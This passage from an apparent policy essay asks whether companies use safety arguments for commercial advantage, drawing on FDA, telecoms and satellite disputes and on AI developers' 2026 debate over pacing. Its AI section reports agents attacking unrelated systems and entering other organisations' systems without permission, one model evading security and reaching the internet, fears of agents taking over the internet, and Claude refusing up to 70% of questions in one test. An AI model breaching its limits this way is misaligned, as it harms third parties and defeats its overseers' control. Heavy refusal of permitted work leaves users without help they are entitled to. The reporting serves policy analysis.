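Nearly all of this evidence concerns established firms slowing newcomers. It supports the general claim that companies use safety arguments for commercial advantage, but it is little help in estimating how often a trailing firm uses them against a leader. The law produces much of this pattern, because Section 505(q) covers only petitions about certain pending applications, and the leading firm normally has its approval already. A count of such petitions would therefore include few attempts to restrain leaders, even if such attempts were common.

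Generic companies also petition against one another. The first to challenge a brand's patent can win 180 days in which the FDA may not approve certain later generics, and some have asked the agency to enforce that period. Others have asked it to require particular tests from their competitors. In Carrier and Minniti's study of petitions from 2001 to 2010, generic companies succeeded 28% of the time and brand-name companies 19%. But a generic company that petitions against the next one is behind the brand and ahead of its target, so these cases mostly also protect existing companies against newcomers.

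The gout drug colchicine is a clearer example of the reverse. Several American companies had sold it for decades without FDA approval because it predated modern drug laws. In 2006 the agency began a campaign to make companies prove that such drugs were safe and effective. URL Pharma ran the necessary studies and won approval for its version, Colcrys, in 2009. It then sued to remove the unapproved versions from the market and raised the price from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, as Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. Later in 2010, the FDA ordered the other companies to stop selling theirs.

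URL Pharma's trial was useful because it showed that a low dose relieved gout attacks about as well as the traditional high dose, with far fewer side effects. Patients and insurers paid a high price for the drug, but this was due to the exclusive rights that came with approval rather than the trial itself. The case is good evidence that a late entrant can gain when established sellers have to meet a higher standard. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, because the FDA had adopted the policy before URL Pharma won approval, and the company was demanding enforcement of an existing requirement rather than proposing a new one.

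## Case records from telecoms

For about 15 years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, held AT&T to rules that it did not apply to AT&T's smaller long-distance competitors. These rules were about prices rather than safety. In a later dispute over satellites, SpaceX's competitors did make safety arguments, and the FCC answered each one.

### AT&T as a dominant carrier

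In 1980 the FCC divided telephone carriers into "dominant" ones, which could raise prices without losing too many customers, and all others. AT&T was the only dominant long-distance carrier. Carriers had to publish their prices in documents called tariffs, but AT&T had to file its tariffs earlier than its competitors and justify them with evidence of its costs. The FCC reasoned that MCI, a much smaller competitor, needed little supervision because a customer it overcharged could switch to AT&T. AI laws that apply only to the largest developers rest on a similar assumption, that a few firms create most of the danger.

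The FCC soon let the smaller carriers stop filing tariffs. In 1985 it tried to forbid them from filing, but MCI sued and won. A filed tariff was useful to a carrier because it bound every customer without a separate contract. MCI therefore wanted filing to be compulsory for AT&T and optional for itself.

The duty to file was intended to protect customers from high prices, but it also gave AT&T's competitors advance notice of its plans. They could protect themselves from a price cut by matching it before it took effect or by asking the FCC to block it. In the late 1980s, for example, MCI and others objected to packages that AT&T designed for individual large customers, arguing that the packages discriminated unlawfully against other customers.

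AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. Its competitors argued that it still had market power, which was true of some services. Until 1993, a business that changed its supplier of toll-free 800 service had to give up its number, which it might have spent years advertising. The FCC later explained that this gave AT&T significant market power, because it had once been the only supplier and still held most of the numbers. That reason for regulating AT&T disappeared when customers could keep their numbers after switching. The FCC had already found substantial competition in most other business services and relaxed the rules for them in 1991, a decision it largely reaffirmed in a later order (FCC, 1995).

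AT&T also tried to extend the filing duty to its competitors, as a leader facing a targeted rule should do in the two-firm example. The law required every carrier to file tariffs but let the FCC "modify" this requirement. MCI and the government argued that the FCC could therefore make filing optional for smaller carriers. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–3, according to Ballotpedia's *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*. Justice Scalia (1994), in *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, held that to modify a requirement means to change it moderately, not to abolish it for a large part of the industry. He accepted that the FCC's policy might be better than the one Congress had chosen.

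The FCC had meanwhile tried letting smaller carriers file a range of prices instead of exact ones. AT&T and three regional telephone companies challenged this too. In its opinion, published by Justia, the appeals court observed that the policy gave the smaller carriers a competitive advantage. The court struck the policy down in 1995.

In October 1995 the FCC stopped classifying AT&T as dominant in domestic long distance. AT&T still had more than half the market, but the FCC reasoned that its competitors had enough spare capacity to take its customers if it raised prices. The decision also removed price limits from AT&T's remaining long-distance services, as the FCC noted the following year. The State of Hawaii and General Communications, an Alaskan competitor, asked the FCC to reconsider, according to a later FCC notice.

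Twelve parties opposed AT&T's request for the same treatment in international service. The FCC examined AT&T's market share, how readily its customers would switch, whether competitors could expand, and its costs and resources. It granted the request in May 1996 (FCC, *Motion of AT&T Corp. to be Declared Non-Dominant for International Service*). Commissioner James Quello wrote that keeping AT&T's dominant status would achieve nothing "except inequitably burdening AT&T". MCI had as much to gain from burdening AT&T in 1995 as in 1980, but the case for doing so had become much weaker.

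### SpaceX's request to lower its satellites

SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access from thousands of satellites in low orbit. In April 2020 the company asked the FCC to let it operate 2,814 of them at 540–570 km instead of 1,100–1,300 km. It had already moved another 1,584 to about 550 km. SpaceX said the change would improve both its service and safety. A satellite that fails at the lower altitude falls back into the atmosphere within about five years, but one at the higher altitude can stay in orbit for centuries.

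The application attracted nearly 200 filings, according to the FCC's order, which Viasat (2021) attached to its notice of appeal. Among the objectors, Amazon best fits the label of trailing firm. It had won approval in July 2020 for 3,236 satellites that would orbit just above SpaceX's new altitudes, but it had not launched any, while SpaceX had launched more than 1,400.

Viasat sold internet access from geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up and keep pace with the Earth's rotation. It was behind Starlink in low-orbit technology but well ahead in sales, with roughly 600,000 American subscribers in early 2021, when Starlink had about 10,000 users. Viasat therefore had an established business to protect.

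DISH sold satellite television and wanted to use some of SpaceX's frequencies for 5G. OneWeb was building a competing low-orbit network and was in bankruptcy proceedings when it filed its first comments. Even Astroscale, which raised concerns about failed satellites, had a commercial interest because its business was removing debris from orbit.

The dispute over interference also concerned priority. The FCC considers satellite networks in groups called processing rounds. Networks in the same round share frequencies, while those in a later round must avoid harmful interference with earlier ones. SpaceX belonged to a round that closed in 2016, and Amazon to one that closed in 2020. Amazon, Viasat, DISH and others argued that SpaceX had redesigned its network so thoroughly that the FCC should move it to the 2020 round. SpaceX would then have lost its priority over Amazon.

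Both companies also asked for general rules that would favour them. In April 2020 SpaceX petitioned the FCC to add protection for earlier networks to its rules. Ten weeks later Amazon petitioned the FCC to list the changes to a network that would normally make it lose its place in the earlier round.

### What the FCC accepted and refused

The FCC approved SpaceX's application in April 2021 and denied every petition against it, but it adopted some of the objectors' proposals as conditions of the licence.

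| Request | Who made it | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all satellites at or below 580 km | Amazon | Adopted |
| Move SpaceX to the 2020 round | Amazon, Viasat, DISH, OneWeb and others | Refused, but SpaceX must accept extra interference that results from its redesign |
| Monitor failed satellites | Viasat and Astroscale | Adopted, with a report every six months |
| Keep each satellite within 2.5 km of its assigned altitude | Viasat | Refused |
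| Make SpaceX responsible for avoiding collisions | Kepler, a small satellite operator | Refused |
| Require an environmental assessment | Viasat and The Balance Group, an environmental organisation | Refused |

The 580 km limit kept Starlink out of the orbits that Amazon planned to use. It was a small concession for SpaceX, which had told the FCC that it would accept such a limit, according to Copernical, a space news site. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire (2021) that the decision was "a positive outcome" and that the conditions addressed the company's primary concerns. Musk also praised the FCC, calling it "fair & sensible". In August 2021 Kuiper Systems (2021), the Amazon subsidiary that held the licence, asked the FCC to change a condition of that licence to match one in the SpaceX order, which Kuiper had opposed.

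The monitoring requirement had a clearer basis in safety. Working satellites can steer away from a collision, so the FCC concentrated on those that fail before SpaceX can bring them down. It estimated the risk as

satellites launched × share that fail this way × chance that a failed satellite collides

By April 2021, 20 of 1,383 satellites, or about 1.5%, had failed this way. Viasat complained that this count left out 60 prototypes, and including them raised the rate to about 2%. Each failed satellite had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting something. If SpaceX launched 10,000 satellites over the 15-year licence, including replacements, and 1.5% failed, the chance of a collision would be about 1 in 67. With 15,000 satellites, it would be about 1 in 44. If 0.5% of 10,000 satellites failed, it would be 1 in 200.

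At that lower rate, about 50 of the 10,000 satellites would fail over 15 years, or just over three a year. The FCC therefore required an extra report explaining the causes whenever three satellites failed within a year. The FCC could then restrict further launches. Viasat had a commercial reason to emphasise Starlink's failures, but they mattered to everyone who used those orbits. SpaceX (2026) was still filing the six-monthly reports five years later.

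The FCC was also sceptical of SpaceX's own safety argument. It agreed that lower orbits were safer than higher ones but gave SpaceX no credit for lowering the risk compared with its earlier plan, because the FCC had approved that plan only conditionally. It judged the new network against government debris guidelines instead.

The FCC rejected Viasat's proposed 2.5 km limit because it could not tell whether packing the satellites into a narrower band would reduce the risk. It rejected Kepler's request because making SpaceX responsible for avoiding collisions might suggest that other operators were not responsible.

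Viasat filed its environmental petition in December 2020, five months after its first objection. It cited the brightness of SpaceX's satellites, debris that might survive re-entry, and chemicals released as satellites burned up. The FCC found the debris claim inaccurate for Starlink satellites, which SpaceX had designed to burn up completely. On brightness, the American Astronomical Society said lower orbits were preferable because the satellites would spend less of the night in sunlight. The FCC promised to monitor SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites.

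Viasat's concern about chemicals has held up better. It argued that aluminium oxide from burning satellites could damage the ozone layer. The FCC thought the evidence was too weak to require an assessment. In 2023 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Daniel Murphy reported that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles it had sampled in the stratosphere contained metals from spacecraft. The effect on ozone remains uncertain, but an assessment would have given regulators a reason to study it sooner.

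### Whether Viasat could sue

DISH and Viasat appealed. In its notice of appeal, Viasat listed the risk of collisions, the cost of avoiding them and "competitive injury" from having to compete with Starlink. Viasat was open about its commercial interest, which later became a legal problem.

In *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), Judge Katsas rejected DISH's argument about interference on its merits. DISH had submitted expert reports that measured interference by its own method, but FCC rules required a different test, which DISH admitted SpaceX passed.

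The court did not decide whether the FCC should have carried out an environmental assessment. To raise that question, Viasat had to show a sufficiently likely injury of the kind the environmental law was meant to prevent. Viasat had only one satellite near Starlink's orbits. For Starlink debris to hit it, a SpaceX satellite would have to collide with something, and a large enough fragment would then have to reach Viasat's satellite without anyone detecting and avoiding it. Katsas called this theory "much too speculative".

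Higher costs and a new competitor were more certain injuries to Viasat, but the environmental law does not protect economic interests. The Balance Group had an environmental purpose but could not show that the decision had injured it or its members. Neither was therefore a suitable party to argue the environmental case. Reuters' *US court upholds SpaceX satellite deployment plan* (2022) reports that Viasat called the decision a setback for space safety and the environment, but the court had not ruled on either.

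The outcome was different when the International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution, challenged SpaceX's next licence. Judge Rao (2024) considered the association's environmental claim and upheld the FCC's decision as lawful and reasonably explained. Rao also rejected DISH's renewed argument that the FCC had paid too little attention to interference.

### When SpaceX objected to its competitors

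SpaceX has since made similar arguments against the companies that opposed it. In 2023 the FCC approved Amazon's plan for limiting orbital debris, with conditions to prevent collisions, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Okays Project Kuiper's NGSO Broadband Satellites*. SpaceX asked the full Commission to review the approval, as the FCC recorded in a later order.

A more serious dispute followed an Amazon launch in February 2026. SpaceX complained that Amazon and its launch company, Arianespace, had released satellites 50–90 km above the approved altitude of 400 km, according to European Spaceflight's *SpaceX Files FCC Complaint Over Ariane 64 Amazon LEO Launch*. SpaceX said that Starlink satellites had made 30 manoeuvres within hours to avoid Amazon's satellites. It wrote of "unmitigable collision risks with dozens of operational spacecraft", as quoted by Behind the Black.

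Amazon replied that SpaceX had caused the congestion by recently lowering some of its own satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks*. Amazon denied breaking any rule and pointed out that SpaceX itself had launched Amazon satellites to 460 km. De Selding's *Amazon Leo to FCC* reports that Amazon also said the altitude could not have surprised SpaceX. SpaceX complained again after Amazon's launch on 30 April, according to Advanced Television's *Amazon Leo, Starlink remain at loggerheads* (2026).

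Both companies may be partly right. If Starlink satellites had to make 30 manoeuvres, the risk was real, but Amazon's higher release altitude and SpaceX's lower orbits could both have contributed to it. The FCC can check the approved altitude, the actual altitude and what each company told the other. It is harder to decide which operator should give way when both have moved, and the FCC declined to assign that responsibility in 2021.

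SpaceX also opposed Amazon's request for more time to launch half its network. In June 2026 the FCC waived the deadline but suspended Amazon's priority in using its frequencies until March 2028 (Stan, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, 2026). Amazon had wanted the FCC to take a similar advantage from SpaceX. In August, SpaceX asked the FCC to block a Viasat satellite authorisation because of possible interference with Starlink (SatNews, *SpaceX Petitions FCC to Block Viasat Satellite Authorization Over Starlink Interference Concerns*, 2026).

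A company that changes its position when its interests change gives outsiders a reason to discount its general statements about safety. Both sets of objections could still have been true, because they concerned different risks. Amazon objected in 2020 to a plan for thousands of satellites, and SpaceX objected in 2026 to particular launches.

### Outside equipment on AT&T's network

A regulator can sometimes deal with a safety concern without excluding competitors. AT&T long banned its customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephones, saying the equipment could harm the network. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. An appeals court rejected that application of the ban in 1956.

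In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network, but said AT&T could still protect the network with reasonable standards. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective connecting device from it, which again made competitors' products more expensive. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet and that still excluded equipment with a dangerous voltage.

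### Huawei's competitors

Governments have found it harder to write such a standard for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. They worry partly about what Huawei might do in future under pressure from the Chinese government, and they can't learn that by testing today's equipment.

In October 2012 the *Washington Post* reported that Cisco, the leading American maker of network equipment, had told customers in a sales document titled "Huawei & National Security" that fear of Huawei was spreading. Huawei was then a fast-growing challenger with lower prices. The same month, the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to buy from Huawei. Cisco stood to gain, but the committee gave its own reasons, including Huawei's failure to explain its relationship with the Chinese government. Critics replied that the public version of the committee's report contained no proof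 of spying.

Huawei was the leading firm in mobile networks, and Sweden's Ericsson was one of its main competitors. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator banned Huawei's equipment from new 5G networks. Ericsson could expect to win some of the orders Huawei lost, yet its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, criticised the ban as a restriction on competition and lobbied the Swedish trade minister against it.

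Ekholm may have believed in open competition, but he also had a commercial reason to oppose a ban on his largest competitor. Ericsson sold equipment in China, where the government had threatened to retaliate against Swedish companies. In 2021 Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G contract fell to about 2%, from 11% in the previous round. Statements against interest usually carry more weight than self-serving ones, but Ekholm's opposition was only partly against Ericsson's interest. A Swedish appeals court upheld the ban in 2022, relying largely on the security police and the armed forces for its assessment of the threat.

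## AI companies' positions on pausing or slowing development

If trailing firms support safety rules mainly to catch up, they should back a slowdown in AI more often than leading firms do. AI companies' positions since 2023 allow a rough test of this. The test covers few firms, and most of their statements required no sacrifice, so their later conduct matters too.

### The 2023 open letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety standards, and governments to impose the pause if developers didn't quickly agree to one. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, according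 to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*.

At least two signatories ran competing companies. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter, but did not announce it until July. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which was best known for its image generators and released its first language models that April. Most of the other prominent signatories, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics.

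The terms of the pause suited firms that were behind OpenAI. It would have applied only to models more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, so OpenAI could not have trained a successor while other firms remained free to match GPT-4. Google and Anthropic released the first models that clearly matched it about a year later, so a six-month pause might have removed about half of their lag if they had kept working at the same speed. xAI would still have been far behind when the pause ended, since its first model came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4.

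Most of the critics Axios quoted had other objections. The linguist Emily Bender thought the letter exaggerated what the technology could do. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The AI researcher Andrew Ng did raise competition, but he was criticizing governments, calling it "anti-competitive" for them to pause technologies they didn't understand.

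Others accused Musk of trying to slow OpenAI down. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the accusation hilarious and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in writing the letter. Musk had, however, given the institute $10 million in 2015. When Musk announced xAI in July, he said he would still pause the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build such AI well. Mostaque had signed the letter but said he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

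Musk's explanation is coherent, but someone who cared only about catching up could have given the same one. The timing of xAI's registration is more troubling, because people who read the letter in March couldn't have known that its most famous signatory had just founded a competitor.

Even so, being behind didn't reliably predict who signed. Google, Meta and Anthropic all trailed OpenAI, and none of their chief executives signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't sign either, but in April 2023 he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which was close to what the signatories had requested.

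### The July statement and Amodei's September essay

According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that it and the other leading developers set up a way to slow or pause training together. The aim was to leave more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press coverage collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above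 a specified level of capability.

Musk did not join the industry's earlier calls in 2026, although his firm was already behind in July. Its rank changed little between then and September, so rank alone can't explain why he endorsed Amodei's essay. New safety incidents or the approaching midterm elections might explain it. Berkowitz suggests that the industry publicly put safety first in the hope of avoiding a crackdown whose terms it hadn't chosen.

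Amodei gave two reasons for the September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

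He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company at the frontier gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
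3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.

Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If the plan worked as he described, the companies would stay in roughly the same order. That would suit a leading firm, but any slowdown that binds all companies equally would have the same effect.

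Amodei accepted that the American lead over China limits how much time the plan could gain. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Yet in September he had hoped for "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. So the first two steps can't provide all the time he wanted unless China slows down too.

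Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Trailing competitors ordinarily raise this objection to a pause that binds everyone, and American companies that trail Anthropic could raise it too.

### Anthropic's November delay and the waiting periods

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect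 the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from making models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh describes the 14-day rule as a version of this "speed limit" that Anthropic already applies internally.

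The waits delay development by less than their full length, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Suppose a new generation takes 180 days to build, and the newest model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. During a 90-day wait, researchers do 45 days' worth of work, so the generation takes 225 days, or 25% longer. A 60-day wait adds 17%, and Anthropic's 14-day wait adds 4%. If the newest model didn't speed up research at all, the wait would cause no delay.

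The burden on each firm would depend on what triggers the law. If only a model more capable than any other developer's "advances the frontier", the law would burden Anthropic and OpenAI more than Meta or SpaceXAI, and could let the trailing firms close part of the gap. That would be an odd rule for a leading firm to propose if it mainly wanted to hold back the firms behind it. A trigger set at a fixed capability level would not give the trailing firms this advantage.

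The other principles could favour large companies, because much of the cost of testing and evaluation is fixed. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks of commercial models, and government agencies or organisations licensed by them to test those models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The details of each threshold would determine how many small firms bore that cost.

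Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that a careful company can get others to adopt better practices, and can do so more effectively when it is ahead, but he conceded that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated theory of how to make AI safer are therefore both reasons for it to stay near the front.

### How other companies responded

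Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details still needed work. He had already proposed a standards body to test advanced AI, probably funded by industry and modelled on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects these and most of the other responses.

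Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but he insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the process and that other countries, other fields and academia needed a say. Microsoft's models trail those of the leading developers, so it would have less influence over an agreement that only they wrote. The condition suits Microsoft commercially, but it is also reasonable because rules written by three companies would affect many people outside them.

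Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He argued that customers won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, so each developer already has a reason to make its models safe and can slow down by itself. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports that he also cited the risk of liability. He was still arguing against an industry-wide slowdown later that month, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) reports a similar view from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said that a company should pause if it finds that a product is unsafe but should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

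| Company | Rank in September 2026 | Main businesses | View of a coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading | AI models | For |
| OpenAI | Leading | AI models | For |
| Google | At or close to the lead | Advertising, cloud computing, AI models | For, with details to settle |
| SpaceXAI | Trailing | With its parent SpaceX: rockets, satellite internet, data centres, AI models | For |
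| Microsoft | Trailing with its own models | Software, cloud computing, a stake in OpenAI | For, if control is broadly shared |
| Meta | Trailing | Social networks, advertising | Against |
| Nvidia | Supplier to the others | AI chips | Against |
| Chinese developers | Trailing | AI models, many of them open-weight | No comparable movement, according to Berkowitz |

If Google counts as a leader, all three leading American developers backed a slowdown, as did two of the three trailing ones. The third trailing firm opposed it, but a lone opponent would be a trailing firm half the time if rank made no difference. The table therefore does not support the idea that being behind makes a company favour a slowdown, though six firms are too few to refute it.

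The companies' other businesses partly explain their positions. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large developer, and a slowdown in training could reduce their orders. Parekh notes that Huang and Amodei have also disagreed over China all year, and Amodei supports export controls. Microsoft's position is harder to explain. In July it joined Nvidia in leading an open letter defending open-source AI, which Anthropic did not sign, and two months later it welcomed pacing. Meta's position is also hard to explain, because Zuckerberg said that it devotes a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than racing to build AI that improves itself. If so, a limit on that race should hurt Meta less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

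Zuckerberg's argument also has a weakness unrelated to Meta's interests. Customers will punish a developer whose agents disobey them, but they have less reason to care about agents that harm someone else. The recent incidents were of the second kind. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

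On 29 September companies from both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control, which Mascellino lists as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral did not. The accord creates no legal duties and doesn't require anyone to slow down, so signing it is not evidence of a company's view on the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused the leading developers of seeking regulatory capture, presented it as proof that they were "accepting responsibility".

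### Musk's proposal for review by competitors

Musk had made a more specific proposal in the summer, in an interview with *The Economist* that Huamani quotes. Before a developer released a new model, its competitors would have "a week or two" to examine it. Musk said competitors could tell whether a model was fit for release and would "have an incentive to keep the others honest", but he doubted that a government official without deep technical knowledge could make that judgment.

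In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and published the results. Anthropic found two OpenAI models too willing to help with misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Competitors can evidently find real faults in each other's models, but both companies had volunteered, the models were already on sale, and neither company could delay the other's release.

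Musk's version would cover unreleased models, so reviewers would learn what a competitor had built before the public did. A trailing firm would learn more from these reviews than the leader would. It could also save the answers from the leader's model and train its own model on them, unless the rules limited the number of questions and outsiders checked that reviewers had deleted the results. Even with identical rights for every company, SpaceXAI would probably gain more than Anthropic from such an exchange.

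Musk's remarks also do not specify who would decide what to do about a reported fault. If competitors could only comment, a two-week review would delay each release by two weeks but would not hold up work on the next model. If they could block a release, they would be tempted to use objections to delay rivals, as drug companies were when they filed citizen petitions against generics, and some independent body would have to judge those objections. Conversely, companies that review each other repeatedly may learn to overlook each other's faults.

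Independent evaluators don't have a competitor's conflict of interest, but they may be too friendly to the company they examine. Karpf (2026) raises this objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would apply for jobs there, and that the money to match those salaries would have to come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on the industry and barring them from working for the company for some years.

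### Accusations of self-interest

More broadly, Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he says is winning the race. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that Anthropic wants the government to impose practices the company has already adopted, which would cost it little and its competitors more.

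This point is fair for embedded evaluators, because Anthropic had promised to admit them before any law required it. It applies less well to the November proposals, some of which would probably slow Anthropic more than the firms trailing it. Karpf also overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asks governments to require the first step and says parts of the second need government support.

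Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had made a related complaint about an essay Amodei published in January. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation and says the company had previously watered down bills. It also objects that Amodei worried about takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while working to let such countries invest in Anthropic. These claims are about conduct rather than motives, so anyone can check them.

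Critics have used the wish to catch up to explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to it. On this view, if Musk supports a slowdown, he may want Anthropic to wait while he catches up. But Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, writes that Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown because it would stop Meta from catching up. Each explanation is plausible by itself, since Musk may have expected a rule that bound only the leaders, and Zuckerberg one that bound every large developer. An explanation that fits both support and opposition can't be used to predict either, so testing it would require asking both men about the same rule with the same threshold.

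Amodei acknowledged in September that his advocacy had brought accusations of regulatory capture. In November he replied that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offers a different defence. A developer that thinks its competitors are less careful can consistently ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, because stopping would leave AI development to them. Musk justified founding xAI the same way. The argument is valid if the developer really is more careful than the others, but any developer can believe that about itself.

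### Whether conduct matched words

Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and to some extent both have. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of them had evaded security measures and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said its own delay was precautionary. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

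Pausing alone could set Anthropic back considerably. It was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in late November, so a six-week pause would put it about six weeks behind if both companies otherwise moved at the same speed. But RogerDearnaley estimates that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about as much. If so, the two delays roughly cancelled out, and the companies came close to the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, though without an agreement.

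Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the announced delay would have barely slowed its work. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what they found, which would also be a useful early test of their independence.

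Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models in November, so customers saw no sign of a slowdown that autumn. The companies may still have kept their word, because developers would have started work on those models months earlier, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. Any effects of slower training should appear in 2027.

The companies' fundraising is harder to reconcile with slowing down. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount in any initial public offering, according to Ortutay. It had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, Basu reports. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Even if both companies are sincere, investors who have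 paid for rapid growth will press for it, and a company that wants to slow down will have to resist them.

There is less evidence that SpaceXAI slowed down. On 15 September, three days after Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, a Fortune headline described him overseeing "xAI's biggest expansion yet". A company can expand and still want a slowdown that binds everyone, and Anthropic also kept growing. But Huamani names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators by mid-September, and Musk did not pair his endorsement with a delay to any of his own models. Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, said that Meta had held back its Muse agent over safety and security concerns before releasing it that month, and wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

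## AI laws that apply only above a threshold

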